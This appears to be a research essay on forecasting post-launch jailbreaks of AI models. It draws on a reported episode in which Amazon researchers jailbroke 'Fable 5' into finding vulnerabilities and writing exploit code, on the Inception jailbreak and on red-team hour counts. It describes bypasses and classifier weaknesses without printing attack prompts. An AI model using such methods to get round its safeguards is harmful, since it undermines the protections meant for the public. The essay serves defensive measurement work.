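The second claim led to the model's shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that on the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called government officials about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from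 Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., three and a half days after launch.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the same evening that the vulnerabilities it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known.

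The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by then, so the suspension censored the time to the first universal jailbreak at three and a half days. Anthropic's forecast of several days under expert attack was not properly tested in June, because nobody knows whether any expert team attacked the model continuously in that time. Times measured from July 1 apply to a different set of safeguards.

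### Two readings of Amazon's report

Some officials thought Anthropic's estimate had been wrong. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the flaw or pausing access when it learned of the problem. Officials did not apply the same standard to every developer. One said that other companies' models did not pose the same threat to national security because none had reached Mythos's level.

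This argument has some merit because a bypass matters more when the model is more capable. A technique that gets a weak model to find a minor flaw probably can't get it to find serious ones, but the same technique might get Fable 5 to find flaws that a weak model can't. UK AISI's tests give some support to the idea that a narrow jailbreak can develop into a broad one, since its jailbreak began with single questions and reached multi-step tasks about two days later.

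The launch figures, such as zero successes for 30 public jailbreak techniques, made it surprising when Amazon told the White House two days after launch that it had a working bypass. Amazon's team may have started earlier or had more access than an ordinary user, so two days is not a reliable estimate of the time to first jailbreak.

Anthropic thought Amazon had found the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic had said people would find. It had written before launch that its safeguards were not perfectly robust, and its testers had already found more serious jailbreaks than Amazon's. The strongest evidence for this view is a comparison Anthropic ran afterwards, in which less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

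Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create Microsoft's first bug bounties, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted. She concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that no real bypass had occurred. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures on an open letter arguing that other leading models had the same issue.

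Some of these sources are more useful than others. Anthropic ran the model comparison and chose to show Moussouris the paper. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. If she was right, the letter's signers were relying on their general knowledge of the field. The least partisan evidence probably comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that had imposed the controls. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

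Anthropic has the much stronger case about what the technique unlocked. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon's concern centred on the model writing "proofs of concept", which security teams routinely use to understand and fix flaws. Amazon's report therefore belongs in the record as one minor jailbreak.

It is harder to say whether one minor jailbreak in two days was more than testing had predicted, because Anthropic had forecast that such jailbreaks would occur but not how many. It could have made a rough forecast from its bounty data. At the bounty's rate of one task-specific find per 500 hours, outsiders who spent 3,000 hours attacking Fable 5 before the suspension should have found about six. If Anthropic had published that forecast, Amazon's call would have looked like the first of several expected reports. Without it, officials could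 compare the call only with the zeros.

The true number of hours was probably much larger than 3,000. After the launch, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* generated hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on the two models across 7,826 harmful requests. The public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks, some narrow harmful ones and possibly a universal one. Given that expectation, the one confirmed jailbreak and one disputed claim from June look like a small sample of the jailbreaks outsiders actually had.

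### How the fix changed what counted

Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, because the new classifier flagged more harmless coding work, but it did stop Amazon's technique.

Anthropic soon changed what its models allow. Claude Opus 5, released in July, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. So does Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the original code isn't available and attackers benefit more. Most of what Amazon's researchers did in June would therefore probably no longer count as a jailbreak of Anthropic's newest models.

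A change in what the developer permits can distort a discovery curve. Suppose outsiders find 20 minor jailbreaks of a model in a month, and 15 of them only get it to find flaws in source code. If the developer then permits that activity, the next month's count could fall to five even though attackers are as successful as before. A curve fitted to both months would make jailbreaks appear to be running out. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to reclassify the old finds under the new rules, which is possible only if someone kept a description of each one.

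### Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic had outside teams try to jailbreak Fable 5.1 and described their work in the model's system card. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions (ones that could serve attackers or defenders), and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions. None of these teams found a universal jailbreak.

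Whether a reported break counts as a jailbreak can depend heavily on who reviews it, as the Trajectory Labs result shows. Its testers reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, but Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that the model had done nothing its policy forbids in any of them. In four of the sessions the testers got a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well on their own.

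Anthropic may well be right not to count the four exploits as jailbreaks, but that judgement changes the estimate considerably. With no finds in 74 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one jailbreak every 25 hours. If the four exploits count, the testers found about one every 18 hours, and the upper limit is about one every eight hours. An outsider using the testing as a forecast would need to know which count the public's finds will follow.

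For launches after June, there is little information about jailbreaks found later, and it comes from Anthropic. As of September 1, Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. That covers two months of public use for the repaired Fable 5, a little over five weeks for Opus 5 and launch day for Fable 5.1.

"Critical" is harder to meet than "universal" because Anthropic's severity scale also considers how easily attackers could find and use a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter would score lower. The September statement is therefore compatible with someone having found a universal jailbreak in the summer, but it makes it unlikely that an easy-to-use one had been circulating openly for weeks without Anthropic noticing.

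### OpenAI's models

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing and expected more. Another universal jailbreak after launch would therefore have been weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. For such a model, it is more useful to know whether outsiders find jailbreaks faster than the testers did. Nobody outside can tell without the number of hours UK AISI spent on its rounds and some measure of the public's effort.

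OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the cyber jailbreaks that people had reported against its earlier models, and none produced a working exploit. These reports are indirect evidence of what outsiders find after launch. In software terms, the test estimates Kim's α, the overlap between versions, at zero for these reports. OpenAI still found new techniques against the same model, so a small α doesn't show how quickly people will find the next jailbreak.

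### Reports that stayed open

Each pair so far gives the date someone found a jailbreak and the date the developer closed it. Some reporters dispute the second date.

In July a security researcher, working with people from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, described seven ways to jailbreak large language models. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of December 5, says that Claude was vulnerable to two of them and that Anthropic marked both as resolved after the researcher reported them. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher retried one of them, a technique called Inception, and said that the exact same inputs still worked and that Anthropic had not answered the new reports.

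The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) listed the Inception jailbreak as affecting eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which supports the claim that one technique worked on most of the leading chatbots. The claim that it still worked on Claude months after Anthropic called it resolved rests on one researcher's account.

*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* makes a similar, earlier complaint. It says that its author reported a flaw through four of Anthropic's channels in February 2026 and received no substantive answer in 94 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the 58th day. The paper also says that the new model had the same flaw, that the author reported it again three days after the release, and that Anthropic never restricted the author's account despite their repeatedly producing forbidden content. Nobody else has publicly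 confirmed these claims.

If even one of these accounts is right, it affects the forecasts in two ways. Bishop and Bloomfield's upper limit on the discovery rate grows with the number of times a flaw turns up before a repair holds, so a developer that closes reports too early will also underestimate how many more are coming. And if a flaw passes from one model to its successor, the successor's first jailbreak may need no discovery effort, in which case the time to first jailbreak is however long it takes someone to try the old technique.

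These complaints are also a biased sample, because researchers have little reason to publish their correspondence when the developer replied and fixed the problem. We therefore can't work out from two public complaints what share of reports goes unanswered. That would require the developer's full log of reports.

### The pairs side by side

| Safeguards | Testing beforehand | Public record afterwards |
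|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, one universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, June 9 to 12, 2026 | About 1,000 bounty hours, two narrow jailbreaks; partial success by UK AISI | One minor jailbreak confirmed, one claim disputed; ends with the suspension |
| Fable 5 with the new classifier, from July 1 | Amazon's technique blocked in over 99% of cases | No critical jailbreak known to Anthropic by September 1 |
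| Opus 5, from July 24 | Outside teams attacked some of the same tasks as on Fable 5 | No critical jailbreak known to Anthropic by September 1 |

At face value, the public broke one of these four systems with a universal jailbreak. A 95% interval for a proportion of one in four runs from about 1% to 81%, and even that understates the uncertainty. The rows are not independent, because Anthropic built all four systems on similar principles and two of them protect the same model. The time allowed for a break also ranged from half a week to two months. Two rows use the stricter word "critical", so they could omit a universal jailbreak.

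The public also sees only the cases that companies and journalists chose to publish. Anthropic is the only developer in the table because it publishes more about its jailbreak testing than most. The June row is so detailed because a government shut the model down. If attackers found a universal jailbreak after a launch and kept it secret, the launch would appear in the table as a success, and so would a launch that nobody tried to attack.

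In the one case with hours recorded both before and after launch, the simplest calculation from the clean test gave a reasonable forecast. In the June case, testers found narrow jailbreaks within hours or days, and others appeared in public within days, so the testing was a fair guide to the kind of jailbreak that would come first. Neither case supports treating "no universal jailbreak found" as a prediction that the public won't find one.

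Estimating c would take far more finds than this. Suppose testers and the public each find k jailbreaks and log their hours. If the finds are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates extends by a factor of about e^(1.96√(2/k)) in each direction. That factor is 16 when k = 1, and reducing it to 2 takes about 16 finds in each group. Universal jailbreaks are too rare for that, but narrow ones may be common enough. Fable 5's testers found several narrow jailbreaks in a few weeks, and a developer might collect 16 in the first month after launch if it gave outsiders one fixed definition and asked them to report their hours.

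## Which assumptions carry over to jailbreaks, and a worked forecast

A developer with good records of dates and hours still needs a formula to turn them into a forecast. The formulas from software security make six assumptions, none of which holds perfectly even for software. The table shows how well each one holds for jailbreaks and how a forecaster could adjust.

| Assumption | Does it hold for jailbreaks? | Repair |
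|---|---|---|
| The pool of flaws is finite | Unclear, and developers keep changing the pool | Forecast the next few months, not the total |
| People can count distinct finds | Poorly | Fix a definition and count each severity level separately |
| A fix removes the flaw | Partly | Let some fixes fail |
| Finders work independently | Poorly | Treat linked finds as one event |
| The product stays on the market for years | No | Pool several similar models |
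| Finding ability is steady | Only for short periods | Use effort in place of time, and adjust it for better tools |

### A finite pool of flaws

The exponential and logistic models assume that a product starts with a fixed number of flaws, so each discovery leaves fewer to find. Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks can run out too. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June suspension cut the Fable 5 testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Hall also doesn't say how big the catalogue is or what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked. The fall is probably real, but it covers only known jailbreaks, and new ones may be as plentiful as ever.

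The case against a finite pool is that attackers of AI systems can try a practically unlimited number of inputs. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that an attacker usually changes the input and leaves the code alone, and researchers know dozens and sometimes hundreds of ways to do this for a single type of attack. I think the number of techniques may still be finite, because a million prompts can exploit one weakness, and a good fix would then block them all.

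Developers also add new flaws when they update a product, and *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* describes the classical models as less suited to products that change constantly. If testers find 5% of the remaining flaws each month and the developer's updates add three new ones, the number remaining settles at 60, and testers find three a month for as long as they keep looking.

A falling discovery rate also doesn't prove that flaws will run out. Even in OpenBSD, whose original code became safer, flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, according to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026).

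A short forecast doesn't need the total number of flaws. If a product has 1,000 flaws and people find 1% of the remainder each month, they will find 29.7 in three months. If the supply is infinite and they find ten a month, they will find 30. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) similarly puts an upper bound on the chance that a user of ordinary software runs into an undiscovered defect, without estimating how many defects remain. An AI developer could likewise ask how likely the next few thousand hours of attack are to produce a jailbreak.

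### Finds that people can tell apart

Flaws are harder to count in AI models than in ordinary programs because it is less clear when a model is broken. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that everyone expects these models to make some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from a report of one missed email, and even thousands of missed emails may not matter much, but a repeatable method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting.

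A forecaster should count repeatable jailbreak techniques that do clearly better than simply asking. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, AI systems gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of requests with no jailbreak and 18.65% with one. Counting every unsafe answer as a jailbreak would therefore include many ordinary failures.

The count also depends on which techniques are serious enough to include. Anthropic told SecurityWeek in June that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Hall's count of 11 has no such threshold, so Anthropic and Hall could correctly report different counts for the same model on the same day.

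### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Grading each find is one way out of this dispute. Anthropic calls its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The five levels are informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4), and a reviewer reaches one by adding up scores on these four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | What lowers the score |
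|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the attacker can do that existing tools can't | Other models or tools do the same job, or an expert has to sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work turns the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
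| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. If capability gain is zero, the reviewer assigns level 0 without scoring anything else. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, when nobody can fix the problem soon or when the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one.

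Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, one level 4 jailbreak is as serious as 64 at level 1, so a total count across levels would mean almost nothing. The forecaster needs a separate count for each level.

The moving baseline is a bigger problem for a time series. Reviewers measure capability gain against the tools that exist on the day of the review, which is why the Log4Shell example scores zero today. Suppose outsiders find ten jailbreaks a month for six months, all for the same kind of task, which no public tool can do at first. At the end of the third month, another company releases a model that does the task freely. The graded count is 30 for the first three months and zero for the next three. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 30 would fit the cumulative count well, and it would look as if jailbreaks had run out even though attackers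 were still finding ten a month.

The baseline can also raise the count. If an old technique still works on a more capable new model, it may unlock something new and move up a level or two.

A forecaster can avoid both errors by grading every find against the tools available on one chosen date, and keeping a second, up-to-date grade for deciding how urgently to respond. Grades from different scales shouldn't go into one series. Even one organisation's grades may not be comparable over time, since 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* announced seven new attributes for 0DIN's own scale.

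### A fix that removes the flaw

Software vulnerability discovery models usually assume that a flaw disappears once the vendor fixes it. Jailbreaks fit this assumption better than software does in one respect, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once. Lbath and colleagues note that a patch for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

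But the change may fix only part of the weakness. Bieringer and colleagues argue that some reported weaknesses of AI systems may be impossible to fix, and Cattell and colleagues say that a repair can mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose. Outsiders often can't check whether the change worked, because users don't see which version they are using.

The most useful early evidence on how well a fix for one jailbreak blocks similar ones comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested six types of jailbreak on three models, each protected by a classifier that read the user's message. The defender saw one successful example of each type. Another AI model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. Attacks of the same types became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and variants that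 the defender had not seen became more than 15 times less likely to succeed.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained on the original examples alone, attacks from both groups still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Even after a 15-fold reduction, a variant that used to work on 30% of attempts still works on 2%, so an attacker needs about 50 tries on average instead of about three. The reduction helps much more if the developer watches for repeated failures and closes accounts. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer would notice successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they warned that a quick response is no help when a single answer can do serious harm. The variants were also fixed in advance. Attackers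 who tune their methods to a particular defence have since broken many other defences that looked strong, so real attackers would probably do better than these variants.

Commercial evidence is more limited. The block rate of over 99% that Anthropic reported for its June classifier covers only the technique the company trained it to stop. A developer could also easily get a good result by refusing anything that looks like a known jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* predicts that more developers will do this, and its makers may test separately whether a system refuses because of the jailbreak's style or because of the harmful request inside it. Refusing based on style would do little against a technique with a new style.

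Forecasters can account for failed fixes by giving each fix a probability of failing. If one fix in four fails, and someone finds the same technique again each time, each technique is reported 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times on average. A forecast of 30 distinct techniques then becomes a forecast of 40 reports.

### Finders who work independently

Software companies have long relied on the idea that two people seldom find the same flaw at about the same time. Lbath and colleagues describe this as a presumption behind disclosure practice, since a company can fix a reported flaw quietly if nobody else is likely to find it before the fix. AI tools weaken this presumption because people who run the same tool on the same code will often get the same results.

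Jailbreakers are even less independent, because they read each other's posts and adapt each other's techniques. 0DIN's catalogue is an organised form of this sharing. Private bounty participants who have signed NDAs are probably closer to independent, though they have read the same public material.

Dependence causes the largest errors when a forecaster uses overlap to estimate the number of flaws. Suppose two teams each find ten jailbreaks, and five are the same. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks. If the teams worked independently, the second team presumably found about half of all the jailbreaks, so the total is about 20. If both teams started from the same blog posts, the overlap would be weak evidence of the total, which could be 200.

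Ozment's method of merging linked finds into one event also works for jailbreaks. If someone publishes a technique and nine variations follow within a week, the forecaster records one event with ten reports. Forecasts of events are steadier than forecasts of reports, but the developer still needs enough staff to handle the reports.

### A product that stays on the market for years

Windows 95 had almost nine years to complete its S-shaped curve of vulnerability discoveries. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, added a new cyber classifier on July 1, and retrained the biology classifier in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the retraining cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 and Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and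 less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before.

That makes three releases and two large changes to the safeguards in about five months. Nguyen and Massacci raised the same problem with browsers, arguing that after enough updates, the forecaster is no longer counting vulnerabilities in the same application. The discovery curves for the first six versions of Chrome had visibly different shapes. Browsers did last long enough to supply the six monthly totals the researchers needed to fit a curve, but no Fable model was the latest one for that long.

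Some continuity remains between models, because old techniques sometimes work on new ones and developers tend to reuse safeguard designs. Kim's multi-release curves allow for this overlap. But each model provides so little data that a forecaster has to pool several launches and treat them as samples from one family.

The models pooled for a forecast must be similarly hard to jailbreak. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see what it would cost to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers needed less than $300 per model to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An average across the four would not describe any of them. Pooling one developer's successive models is safer, but 0DIN's falling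 counts suggest that older models were easier to break, so the forecaster should give older launches less weight.

### Steady ability to find flaws

Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that most software used to be safe partly because experts had no time to look at it, and that automated discovery has ended this protection. The jump in Firefox fixes in April 2026 shows how automated discovery can make a forecast too low. Jailbreak hunters also have automated tools, which improve with each generation of models.

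It is reasonable to assume that the ability to find jailbreaks stays steady over a few weeks, but clearly not over a year. Measuring effort in hours only helps if an hour of work stays equally productive. For jailbreaks that both an old tool and a new one can find, a forecaster can work out how productive an hour with the new tool is by running it on an old model.

After Anthropic changed its automated attacker test, which allows up to 400 calls to the model per task, it ran the new version eight times on each of Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 proved about as robust as Fable 5. Comparing Fable 5.1's result on the new test with Fable 5's result on the old one would have made any effect of the test change look like a difference between the models.

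### A forecast with invented inputs

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a vulnerability discovery model fitted to dated jailbreaks of a launched AI model. The closest published work fits curves to repeated attempts with a known technique. The data probably exist, since 0DIN says it receives hundreds of reports a month, but the dates, versions and hours are not public. The forecast below therefore uses invented inputs to illustrate the method, and is not a prediction about any real model.

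A developer wants the chance that outsiders will find at least one universal jailbreak in the 12 weeks after launch. It needs four inputs:

- **Earlier launches.** The developer pools its previous models and judges that a model like this one has an even chance of lasting 200 skilled hours. That is the same as a flat prior plus 200 clean hours.
- **Testing.** Skilled testers spend 1,000 hours on the final version and find no universal jailbreak.
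- **Public effort.** Skilled outsiders will spend 9,000 hours in total.
- **Productivity.** One public hour is worth c hours of testing, and c is 1 to begin with.

The clean hours add up to 1,200. By the n/(n + m) formula, the chance of no universal jailbreak in 9,000 more hours is 1,200/10,200, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one is about 88%. If the public is three times as productive as the testers, its 9,000 hours count as 27,000, and the chance of at least one rises to about 96%.

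To say when the jailbreak might come, the developer needs a curve for effort. A logistic curve is a fair guess, since outsiders take time to learn a new model and later move on to the next one:

E(t) = 9,000/(1 + e^(6 − t))

E is the total number of skilled hours spent by week t. This logistic curve describes effort rather than discoveries, so it flattens only when people stop looking.

| Weeks after launch | Skilled public hours so far | Chance of a universal jailbreak, c = 1 | Chance, c = 3 |
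|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 162 | 12% | 29% |
| 4 | 1,073 | 47% | 73% |
| 6 | 4,500 | 79% | 92% |
| 8 | 7,927 | 87% | 95% |
| 12 | 8,978 | 88% | 96% |

The shape of the effort curve affects the timing but not the final figure. If all 9,000 hours came in the first two weeks, as they might for a famous model, the chance would reach 88% by then.

The developer can update the forecast as the weeks pass. Two weeks without a universal jailbreak would lower the chance of one at some point in the 9,000 hours only from 88% to 87%, because effort starts slowly and those weeks add just 162 hours to the 1,200 hours of evidence the developer already has. Six weeks without one would lower the chance to 44%.

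These figures are for any jailbreak that someone finds, whether or not the developer learns of it. If finders report only one universal jailbreak in ten, the chance that at least one is reported is 43%, the same as the chance that the public finds one in 900 hours of searching.

Narrow jailbreaks are common enough to forecast as a count. Suppose the testers also found six of them, at a steady rate of one every 167 hours. If the rate holds, outsiders will find 54 in 9,000 hours. If the rate starts to fall as 1/t after hour 1,000, as in Anderson's model, they will find 6 × ln(10), or about 14. If one fix in four fails, the range becomes 18 to 72 reports. A range that wide is appropriate for six data points, and officials could still have used it in June to see that a single narrow jailbreak was nothing unusual.

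### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their starting values. The first three inputs vary by a factor of four in each direction. Productivity varies by a factor of ten, because data from even the best-documented launch, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers demonstration, don't narrow its range further.

| Input | Low and high values | Chance of a universal jailbreak |
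|---|---|---|
| Hours the prior is worth | 50 to 800 | 90% to 83% |
| Clean testing hours | 250 to 4,000 | 95% to 68% |
| Skilled public hours | 2,250 to 36,000 | 65% to 97% |
| Productivity, c | 0.1 to 10 | 43% to 99% |

Productivity matters most to the forecast, mainly because its value is unknown. It is multiplied by the public hours, so the same percentage error in either has the same effect. The prior hardly matters because the test results have five times as much weight.

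More testing would lower the chance, but getting it down to 50% would take as many hours without a jailbreak as the public will spend, or 8,800 hours of testing on top of the prior's 200. If c is 3, it would take 26,800 hours of testing. If the developer retrained its classifier 900 hours into the test and counted only the hours after that, the forecast would rise to 97%.

The formula assumes that every model breaks eventually, and this assumption can matter as much as productivity. The developer might instead think there is a 20% chance that this model has no universal jailbreak. A model without one always passes a 1,000-hour test, while under the prior the others pass only one time in six. After a clean test, the 20% rises to 60%, and the forecast is 35% instead of 88%.

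That large change rests on an opinion, and the record so far gives the opinion little support, since Davies said his team at UK AISI had broken every system it tried. A developer that starts from 5% would get a forecast of 67%. Anyone who publishes such a forecast should state their starting figure, because a hopeful developer could get almost any answer it wanted by adjusting that figure.

### Scoring the forecast

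Before launch, the developer has to write down what would count as a universal jailbreak, which date fixes the severity baseline, which version of the safeguards the forecast covers and when the forecast period ends. If it settles these points afterwards, it can find a reason to exclude an inconvenient jailbreak.

*A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* offers a template that defines a release, a horizon (the number of months since release) and an observed sample (the vulnerabilities found by then). For jailbreaks, the release would be one model with one version of its safeguards, and the horizon would be counted in weeks. The forecaster makes a forecast at each horizon, leaves it unchanged, and scores it on what happens later. If the developer withdraws the model early, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5, the forecast is still scored over the hours outsiders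 had spent on the model by then.

The simplest score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. The 88% forecast scores 0.014 if outsiders find a universal jailbreak and 0.78 if they don't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A single launch can't show whether 88% or 96% was the better forecast, since both make a jailbreak likely. If the true figure were 96%, it would take about 85 launches on average, more than any developer makes, for yes-or-no results to favour it over 88% by 20 to 1.

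Recording the effort before the first universal jailbreak would identify the right value of c much faster. For each launch, we can look up the chance the forecast gave of a jailbreak by the time one was found. With c = 1, for example, that chance is 25% for a jailbreak found after 400 public hours. Over many launches, a good forecast would spread these percentages evenly between 0% and 100%. If c is really 3, half of the percentages from the c = 1 forecast would be below 25%, and about 15 launches would be enough to favour the right value by 20 to 1. One developer would still need several years to make that many launches, but several developers might need only a year or two if they agreed on definitions and published their hours.
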